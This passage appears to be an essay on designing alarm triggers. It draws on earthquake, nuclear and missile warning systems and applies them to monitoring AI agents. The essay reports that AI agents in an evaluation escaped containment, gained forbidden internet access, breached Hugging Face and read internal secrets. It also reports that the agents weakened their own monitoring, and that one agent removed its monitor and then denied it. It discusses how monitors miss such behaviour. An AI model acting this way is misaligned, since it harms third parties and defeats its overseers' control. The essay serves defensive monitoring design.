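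An alarm system can also misinterpret a real signal that several stations detect. In August 2018, waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near Fiji led the agency to wrongly forecast a magnitude 5.9 earthquake off Japan's Boso Peninsula. In December, a distant earthquake near Russia's Commander Islands caused a similar error. Waves from so far away can reach many stations within a short time, so requiring a second station to confirm the signal does little to filter them out. Both predicted intensities were below the threshold for a public warning, so neither error triggered phone alerts to the general public.

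The Japan Meteorological Agency's *緊急地震速報評価・改善検討会 技術部会（第５回）資料* (2014) lists an excessive public warning on 8 August 2013, after an earthquake in northern Wakayama, and discusses measures against noise in response. Requiring a second station to detect the earthquake wasn't enough, because two stations can both detect a real earthquake while noise in one of them greatly inflates its estimated size. If a response depends on the size of an event, the monitors' estimates of that size need to agree too.

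The agency now makes such a check by comparing the estimated magnitude with the shaking at stations close to the supposed source. It discards the estimate if those stations have barely moved. This could cause it to miss earthquakes, but a second method called PLUM provides a backup. PLUM predicts that shaking measured within 30 kilometres of a place will soon arrive there, without using an estimate of the source. The agency accepts a prediction from either method, and uses the stronger one when both have a prediction for the same earthquake. PLUM gives at most about 10 seconds of warning, because it has to wait for strong shaking to reach a nearby station.

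### The alarms before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had much more time than an earthquake system when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and it received several warnings. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and had turned a service that supplied them with software packages into an unauthorised message board.

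| Date in 2026 | Sign | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed an outage of the package service | Responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials; cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July |
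| 11–13 July | Agents breached Hugging Face | The evaluations continued |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts | Responders began to stop the runs that afternoon |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and the one on 5 July came almost six days before it. OpenAI had enough time to confirm either alert, so a faster monitor would have helped little unless people had responded differently.

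The delay mattered more on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents took control of a machine in OpenAI's research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it took until the next day to link the agents to Hugging Face.

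### Detection, interpretation and authority

The first failure was in detection. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run those monitors on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company's general security tools watched for suspicious network and account activity, which is only indirect evidence that an agent has gone beyond its task. Hugging Face announced the breach three days before OpenAI received the alert that led it to its own agents.

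Responders misinterpreted the agents' activity even when they detected it. On 27 June, they learned that agents were using a message board and moving through the network, but did not consider this a reason to stop. The agents had gained administrator access to the package service on 26 June, but responders did not discover this until 5 July. By then, the leaders in charge apparently did not know about the message board found eight days earlier. They repaired the service and restarted the evaluations. The agents regained internet access early on 8 July and built a new board later that day.

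A coincidence window of a few weeks might have helped. If OpenAI had kept the June alert open and attached it to the evaluation, the July alert would have counted as a second vote against the same activity. The two alerts could then have kept the workload stopped until somebody explained both. Keeping the June alert open across shifts would have required a shared record and a person responsible for it.

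It is harder to tell whether anyone lacked the authority to stop the run. OpenAI's technical report says the on-call staff on 27 June "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says they decided that it was unnecessary. Their advice may have been final, or someone else may have made the decision. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The authority to approve a restart matters as much here as the authority to stop, because the breach followed a restart.

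Responders must also be able to stop everything. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, but reported shutting down the affected family of research models only on 23 July. It found and shut down another version on 29 July. It is now building tools that can find and halt evaluations across the company by type of task, agent or workload.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, although the company says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, independently reviewed the agents' behaviour. Their investigation focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and left out the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems (Redwood Research, 2026), so it offers little outside evidence on how responders handled the June and July alerts.

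### Reverse the burden of proof

OpenAI's new rules start with a goal of notifying security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and those people may end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June the run continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run continues only if they can show that the alert was false, so the run pauses if they are unsure. If OpenAI had applied the rule on 19 July and paged someone at once, the run would have paused by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

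Suppose a company receives 30 severe alerts in a month, one of them real. In half an hour, responders can clear 80% of the false ones, but they wrongly clear a real one 5% of the time. An average of 5.8 false alerts remain unresolved. If each leads to a four-hour pause, the company loses about 23 hours of work.

An unresolved alert now has about a 14% chance of being real, up from 3% when it arrived, because responders have cleared most of the false ones. Pausing is worthwhile if letting a real incident continue is more than six times as bad as a needless pause. If responders could clear only half the false alerts in time, the company would lose 58 hours, and an unresolved alert would have only a 6% chance of being real. In that case, giving responders better records would save more work than weakening the rule.

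The Japanese agency does the opposite by default and cancels a one-station forecast if no other station confirms it. Both defaults can be right. An earthquake large enough to matter should reach nearby stations within seconds, so if they detect nothing, that is strong evidence against one. But if investigators still can't explain an agent's behaviour after half an hour, the alert is more likely to be real than when it was raised.

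An alert is not a false positive just because responders can explain the activity. On 27 June, responders traced the activity to an evaluation in which agents were supposed to attack software. Someone in the same position might close the alert as expected behaviour, even though the agents really were moving through the network. OpenAI should let responders clear an alert only if the activity did not happen or someone had authorised it, and should require them to record which.

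The rule also covers only alerts that the system rates as most severe. The agents that weakened their own monitoring in October received a lower rating, so their alerts did not start the 30-minute clock.

### Check whether thirty minutes is short enough

Half an hour is easily short enough if the alarm goes off when an agent leaves its isolated environment, which happened more than a day before the breach. It is too long if the first alarm comes during the breach itself. On 11 July, agents shared Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 29 minutes after uploading a file to Hugging Face. If a monitor had voted at the moment of the upload, the half hour would have ended a minute after the credentials were shared.

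OpenAI could set different time limits for different warning signs. People might have 30 minutes to investigate an agent that is probing the edge of its environment, while an agent already using someone else's credentials would need to be paused automatically and immediately. Some of these pauses would be mistakes, but people could review them afterwards and restart the work.

OpenAI is also working on infrastructure to stop evaluations if the people it pages do not respond quickly. This treats an unanswered page like a monitor that has stopped reporting. It protects against a responder being asleep or having no signal, but a broken paging service could then stop every evaluation that raises an alert. Saving the state of a run before stopping it would reduce the work lost to those mistakes.

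Accounts differ on how much is automated. In August, OpenAI described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as an end goal. After OpenAI's October announcement, RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reported that the system could already stop affected workloads automatically when a threat was critical.

### Spend more on checking as suspicion grows

The layered monitoring described earlier also matches the depth of the investigation to the strength of the trigger. *Activation probes*, which are classifiers that need little compute, look for patterns in a model's internal activity. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent can read the whole transcript, check what the evaluation was for and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. NDTV Profit reports that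 OpenAI uses one kind of investigator to look for security incidents that need intervention and another to look for misaligned behaviour worth studying.

OpenAI sends its most sensitive work straight to the reviewing model, skipping the probe, the layer that uses the least computing. This applies to frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and to all internal use of Codex. Skipping the probe takes more computing, but a probe then can't cause a miss by failing to flag something.

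The reviewer checks these agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. A long turn can therefore delay the first vote. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. Even then, a pause could come 90 minutes after the agent crossed a boundary if the check, the notification and the human decision each took their full 30 minutes.

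OpenAI's own replay of the July incident produced an alert much sooner, after about half an hour. But OpenAI had first used its investigation to make the monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident, so the replay was partly a test on material it had already studied. Replaying one incident also can't measure the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that paged people every half hour regardless of what was happening would have passed.

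According to the technical report, the agents' first internet access after the rebuild came at 00:06 on 8 July, about 76 hours before the breach of Hugging Face began. OpenAI claims that the replayed alert came more than 30 hours before the breach, which fits better with a second escape on the night of 9 July. If the alert was for that second escape, the monitors may have missed the first, or OpenAI may not have counted it as an escape.

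The September alert is better evidence because it came from a live run that nobody had used to tune the monitors. According to Business Today, it came early enough for people to investigate during the run. But it is a single success that OpenAI itself reported, and it doesn't show how many escapes the monitors missed.

OpenAI then extended its response well beyond the run that had set off the alarm. Diario TI reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for all its frontier models while it strengthened their containment. RBC-Ukraine adds that it isolated an internal prototype, encrypted the prototype's weights and restricted access to it. An alert about one agent can justify stopping others that depend on the same barrier, because they could use the same gap.

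## Test the alarm and argue for the choice of trigger

A designer has to convince other people that the trigger will sound the alarm during the event and at no other time. Clause 4.4.1 of the 1997 edition of ANSI/ANS-8.3, the US standard for criticality alarms, sets out what this argument must cover. Designers must consider how to avoid false alarms, and may do so by using reliable single detector channels or by requiring two or more detectors to respond at the same time. A redundant system must still meet the standard's detection criterion if any one channel fails.

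### One rule for false alarms and failed detectors

The last requirement also applies to two detectors that must agree (2oo2), even though one could argue that the pair isn't redundant because neither detector can sound the alarm alone. When a user asked which systems the word "redundant" covers, the American Nuclear Society replied that with either method, the failure of any single channel or detector must not prevent the system from meeting the detection criterion (ANS, 2020).

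A 2oo3 alarm passes that test, but a bare 2oo2 pair fails it because the pair can't sound the alarm once one detector stops working. Counting a lost detector as a vote helps only if the panel detects the loss.

The detectors' ranges must also overlap enough that, if K detectors have to agree and any one may fail, every place where an accident could happen is within range of at least K + 1. An alarm that one detector can trigger therefore needs two in range, and an alarm that requires two votes needs three. If a plant installs only the two detectors that the US licensing rule requires, it must let either one sound the alarm to pass the single-failure test.

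The reply is harder to apply to a room with one detector. The user also asked whether the clause requires a spare detection station, and ANS answered that it is optional. But if the only detector fails, nothing remains to meet the detection criterion, so ANS seems to permit a single-detector design in this answer and forbid it in the other.

The two answers are compatible if "single channels" means several overlapping detectors, each able to sound the alarm alone. They may also be compatible if a lone detector always reveals its own failure and staff then leave the area. ANS endorsed neither reading and referred the user to a dictionary for the meaning of "redundant". A designer with one detector should explain how people stay safe when it fails, rather than just cite the statement that redundancy is optional.

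The 2020 reply interprets the 1997 text of *Criticality Accident Alarm System*, which the current edition replaced on 9 September 2022. ANSI's summary of the current edition covers its scope and the accident designers must plan for, but not concurrent detectors, so designers should check the current clause before relying on the reply. They should also repeat the single-failure test, because the accident that the remaining detectors must catch is now based on the plant's own operations.

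### Why reactors use three or four channels

Reactor protection systems must still perform their safety function after any single failure, a requirement called the *single-failure criterion*. The US regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, define a single failure as an "occurrence" that results in a loss. One blown fuse that disables two channels would therefore count as one failure. *Reactor Protection System of PWR Design Analysis*, a paper on pressurised-water reactors, explains that designers usually choose 2oo3 or 2oo4 to guard against a single failure.

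Three channels are the fewest that can tolerate both a dead channel and a false vote. Four can still do so while a technician tests one of them.

Curtiss-Wright's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023), a vendor's fact sheet, describes two ways to run such a test. Some plants set the tested channel to "tripped", so that it counts as a vote, while many now bypass it. The table shows both methods applied to the independent monitors from the earlier examples, which are far less reliable than reactor channels.

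| State of a 2oo4 alarm | Rule in effect | Probability of a miss | Probability of a false alarm, per ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four channels working | 2oo4 | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| One channel tripped | 1oo3 | 0.1% | 3% |
| One channel bypassed | 2oo3 | 2.8% | 0.03% |

The vendor says the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, allows bypass testing for a limited time because the added risk is very small. The bypassed system still meets the single-failure criterion, but a 2oo3 system would not, because it would drop to 2oo2 during the same test.

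Meeting the criterion is only part of the argument, because the criterion covers one failure at a time and doesn't account for how likely each failure is. NRC's *Criteria for Safety Systems* also refers designers to separate requirements on natural phenomena and on the conditions around the equipment. Identical channels can also share a design defect. The NRC warns that such defects in digital systems can go undetected despite rigorous testing until an unusual plant condition triggers them in several redundant parts at once. The Salem design could tolerate the failure of either of its two breakers, but poor maintenance had caused both to stick.

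### Missile warning and the cost of confirmation

The US missile warning system of 1980 used two kinds of sensor for confirmation. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and radars then tracked the missile. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, explains that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also reacted to other sources of heat.

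Officers at four command posts discussed ambiguous signals in a formal conference. They held 147 about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or about two a week. If the threat still seemed possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people. The final step, which would have included the President, had never happened. The four threat assessment conferences in that period had different causes:

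| Date | Cause | Would requiring a satellite and a radar to agree have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit | Probably, since there was no launch for the satellites to see |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered the live computer system | Only if officers checked the sensors directly |
| 15 March 1980 | The Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise | No, because the missiles were real |
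| 3 June 1980 | A faulty computer chip changed an outgoing message | Only if officers checked the sensors directly |

The November alert came from test data. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, reported that the data had entered the operational system by accident. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, recounts that the alert woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. He was about to call President Carter when the warning proved false.

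NORAD, the US-Canadian command that analysed the warnings, continuously sent heartbeat messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The June alert occurred when a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, and the displays showed counts such as 200 and 2,020.

*False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from the Defense Secretary to the President, reports that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, took less than two minutes to order crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no attack. Officers suspected an error from the beginning, but the threat assessment conference didn't end until 32 minutes after the first false display. NORAD then changed its software to catch the error.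 Three days later, the fault recurred while staff were trying to reproduce it. The software change didn't catch it in time, and the crews started their engines again.

Having two kinds of sensor couldn't prevent this false alarm, because the fault was in equipment that handled the data after both had reported. Officers rejected the warning because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern and the command posts saw different displays. A designer should compare the final alarm message with evidence that reached the decision-maker by another route. NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer contained missile counts, and added a display of what it was sending.

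Waiting for confirmation leaves less time to decide. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take less. The radars that watched for intercontinental missiles would detect them several minutes after the satellites did. If radar confirmation took six minutes, it would use a fifth of a 30-minute flight but half of a 12-minute one. On 3 June, the time from the first false display to the end of the conference was about as long as an intercontinental missile's whole flight.

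Starting the bombers' engines at the first sign of attack saved time, and the crews could shut them down again. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent. After the June alerts, however, duty officers under most conditions had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds before alerting the crews. This check should prevent similar false starts, but it uses some of the few minutes the aircraft have to escape.

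The senators also asked whether staff could have recognised a real attack while sorting out false data. The Defense Secretary worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. Both concerns remain even when someone correctly identifies each false alarm.

### The case against adding monitors

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make nuclear sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his reasons. An added component can cause all the others to fail. People may make less effort when they expect someone else to catch a problem, which Sagan calls *social shirking*. They may also take more risks because they feel protected, which is known as *overcompensation*.

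Sagan illustrates shared failures with jet engines. He assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines too, for example by fire. Suppose each engine fails on 1% of flights and the aircraft can fly on one. It would be lost on 1% of flights with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. The second engine reduces the risk of losing the aircraft, but the third adds more risk through fires and similar failures than it removes by being a spare.

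Sagan's stronger claim, that a spare can cause a failure, applies where a monitor can disable the system it protects. An AI monitor with administrator access to every other monitor would be an example. A smoke detector is different, because its failure rarely damages the one beside it. The Salem breakers and the 27 student programs show that shared causes can remove most of the benefit of a spare, but they don't show that the spare caused the failure.

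Monitors can shirk only if they know about each other, so shirking affects people more than sensors. After Air France 447 crashed, controllers in neighbouring regions each waited for someone else to notice. On 3 June 1980, by contrast, Strategic Air Command acted within two minutes, although three other command posts were watching for an attack. Its duty officer had explicit instructions, which probably made it harder to leave the decision to others.

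Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that guards aren't independent components but objects that Sagan's result depends on how quickly effort falls. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each added guard. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds:

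| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | Over 99% |

Nobody has published the data needed to choose between these columns. Bunn adds that a larger force can make each guard more effective. Guards in a small force may run away if they expect to lose, and there may be too few of them to require two at every critical task. *Redundancy and Reliability* presents an economic model in which free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable, but the result again depends on how far effort falls.

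Sagan cites the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger as an example of overcompensation. Managers worried about a seal in the cold but relied on a backup seal, and the cold affected both. Other analysts blame production pressure or NASA's gradual acceptance of deviations from its rules. The Buncefield depot is a closer parallel for an alarm because it relied on gauges while running tanks for months without a working overfill switch. But nobody knows whether staff would have been more careful if the tanks had never had a second device.

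Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates all three effects in a force that keeps hiring guards. Security rose at first, then fell, because the ability to control the guards didn't grow with their number and attackers could infiltrate the force more easily. Shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation alone didn't reduce security, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltration. The simulation assumes Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows what would follow from them but doesn't test whether real guards behave that way.

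Ghaffarzadegan also summarises other replies to Sagan. Yellman thinks Sagan overstates the dangers of redundancy, and Apostolakis doubts that an extra guard is redundant at all if one guard can't do the whole job. The same objection applies to calling a 2oo2 pair redundant. Sagan's criticism gives an alarm designer good reasons to check what an added monitor can break and who will rely on it, but it doesn't justify removing a spare without evidence that people have become less careful.

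### How many signs should count as an AI emergency

People who write warning rules for AI also disagree about how many signs to require. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators that people may be losing control of an AI system:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations
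- gradual drift in behaviour

Its warning levels run from 0, when no indicators are observed, to 5, when controls have failed and corrective measures don't work. Level 4 includes three or more indicators converging in one case, widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. The summary doesn't specify whether one of these conditions is enough. If it is, evidence of concealment alone can raise the warning to Level 4. Gomez and colleagues, by contrast, would let one sign, such as the theft of a model's weights, trigger immediate international escalation.

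The two approaches make different assumptions:

| | Three or more signs | One grave sign |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Each sign often appears in harmless cases | The sign is rarely false, or a miss is far worse than a false alarm |
| Independence | The signs provide separate evidence | No second sign is needed |
| Time | Signs can accumulate before the harm becomes irreversible | Waiting for another sign may be too late |

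Suppose that each of the seven indicators appears in 40% of real losses of control and 1% of harmless cases, independently of the others. An alarm that triggers on any one of them would catch 97% of real cases and go off in about 7% of harmless ones. Requiring at least three would catch only 58% of real cases, but would reduce false alarms to about one in 30,000 harmless cases.

The indicators are unlikely to be independent, because one act can fit several definitions. The agent that removed its monitor on 6 October and then denied doing so showed deception. An assessor might also record scheming or self-preserving behaviour, depending on why the agent acted, which OpenAI could not explain. Three labels for one act add little evidence, so it would be better to count separate sources, as with Zanolini's payment monitors.

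The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to develop gradually, which makes waiting more reasonable. Its levels are also meant to track a risk across research and deployed systems, not to stop one program within minutes. A developer could use them to guide policy and still pause an agent after one sign. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for an emergency response and no consensus on the best warning signs. Without records of how often each sign appears in harmless cases, a developer can't show that the threshold in either approach is right.

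### What a test can show

To measure misses, a designer can plant staged events and count how many trigger the alarm. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence. For large n, that rate is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Miss rate the designer wants to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
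|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |

Real events are usually too rare to measure an alarm's miss rate precisely. If one event occurs each month and the alarm catches every one for three years, a designer can conclude only that its miss rate is probably below 8%. Ordinary days are much more common, so the designer can usually measure the false alarm rate more precisely.

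The trials must also be independent. Suppose a developer stages 3,000 incidents that are variations on 30 scripts, and the alarm either catches every variation of a script or misses them all. The test then has only 30 independent trials, so the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

Testing two monitors separately doesn't avoid this work. If each catches 100 staged events without a miss, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 3%. Multiplying the two bounds gives 0.09% for the pair, but that assumes the monitors fail independently. Without that assumption, the developer needs about 3,000 trials of the pair to support a claim of 0.1%.

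Drills test the monitors and also the people and equipment that respond to the alarm. ANS (2014) quotes the criticality standard's requirement to test the entire alarm system periodically. Bunn describes mock attacks on US nuclear sites, in which both sides carry weapons like those in laser tag. The guards know when the test is happening, so the test may not reveal shirking. Bunn recommends that independent teams design the exercises, because guard forces are unlikely to look seriously for their own lack of effort.

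A designer can compare several triggers on the same recorded incidents with little effort. But these tests share the weaknesses of OpenAI's July replay, because a recording can't disable the monitors and people may already have used it to tune them.

Tests can cause false alarms, as happened in November 1979. NORAD took four months of testing and analysis to determine the cause (NORAD, 1980). It then planned a test facility electrically and physically separate from its command centre. A separate facility protects the live system, but tests there can't find a fault in the live wiring. For tests on the live system, a designer can label each test event in a way that the control panel can read but the monitors can't. Responders can then tell a drill from a real event, and the label doesn't make the drill easier for the monitors to detect.

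### Why staged events may be easier

People can stage only the kinds of event they have thought of, and they probably designed the monitors to catch those same kinds. A staged event may also be shorter, cleaner or less damaging than a real one. Somani and colleagues warn that AI models may behave differently in tests than in use.

In the earlier example, a fifth of real events were hard to detect, and a monitor missed 10% of events overall. If only 5% of the staged events are hard to detect, the same monitor misses 4% of them. If either of two such monitors can trigger the alarm, the alarm misses 0.9% of the staged events but 3.6% of the real ones. Running more tests with the same mix of events would make the estimated miss rate more precise but would not correct this error.

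The designer can report results separately for each type of event, then weight them by how common each type is in practice. Weighting corrects a known imbalance in the test, but it can't account for a type of event that nobody imagined. People outside the design team can write some of the events and keep them secret until the test. If staff or customers report a real event that the alarm missed, the next test should include it and others like it.

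### Safety cases for AI monitoring

A safety case connects the test results to the decision. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes it as a structure of claims, evidence and argument that other people can challenge. Thousands of successful tests would not help if they tested for the wrong event. The paper attributes accidents in modern aircraft to mistakes in deciding what the system must do, not to failures in checking that it was built correctly. Its example is the 737 MAX, whose safety requirements did not deal with a fault in one angle-of-attack sensor.

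OpenAI's October plan to require safety cases for monitoring is a step toward this. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to justify running the July cybersecurity evaluations without misalignment monitors, or the system would have stopped the evaluations.

Automatic termination gives teams a reason to write the case before they start work, but the case may still be weak. A broad category could combine closely monitored coding agents with others that few monitors cover, and a team under pressure might copy an old argument for a new model. OpenAI would also need to decide who can reject a case. Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the people who judge whether an attack is under way from those who respond to it. Similarly, someone outside the team that wants to run the agents should approve the case.

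### A one-page argument

The example below uses hypothetical figures for an invented company that runs 2,000 AI agent sessions a day. The company has two monitors and has to decide whether a vote from one of them is enough to pause a session.

| What the case must establish | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Event | An agent connects to an address outside its approved list. |
| Monitors | A network gateway checks the traffic, and an AI reviewer reads the agent's transcript. |
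| Trigger and response | Either vote pauses the session. Two votes stop all sessions of that type. |
| Time | The fastest credible harm takes ten minutes. The pause takes effect within two. |
| Misses | In 300 independent staged events, the gateway missed 20 and the reviewer missed 25, but they never missed the same one. The upper bound for the single trigger is 1%. |
| False alarms | In 100,000 ordinary sessions, one or both monitors voted falsely in 400. The company expects eight false pauses a day and can review 50. |
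| Why one vote is enough | Requiring both votes would cut the 400 false pauses to 10 but miss 45 of the 300 staged events. |
| Costs | About one session in 10,000 contains the event. A single trigger is better if a miss is more than 260 times as bad as a false pause. The company estimates 2,000 times. |
| Shared causes | The monitors use separate records and networks. Both use one paging service, but the automatic pause doesn't need it. |
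| Loss of a monitor | The remaining monitor would miss 7% or 8% of events. New sessions stop after an hour without both. |
| Interference | Agents can't edit either monitor. Neither stopped reporting in 60 staged attempts to interfere, so the upper bound is 5%. |
| Main doubt | The company's own staff wrote the staged events, so real ones may be harder. |
| Approval and expiry | The head of security approves the case. It expires after 90 days, or earlier if a model or monitor changes. |

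A reviewer should first check the estimate that one session in 10,000 contains the event. If the true figure is one in 100,000, the single trigger is justified only if a miss is at least 2,600 times as bad as a false pause. The company estimates that a miss is 2,000 times as bad, so requiring both votes would then be the better choice. The better choice changes at about one event in 77,000 sessions, or one every five or six weeks, so the company could soon check its assumption against its own records.
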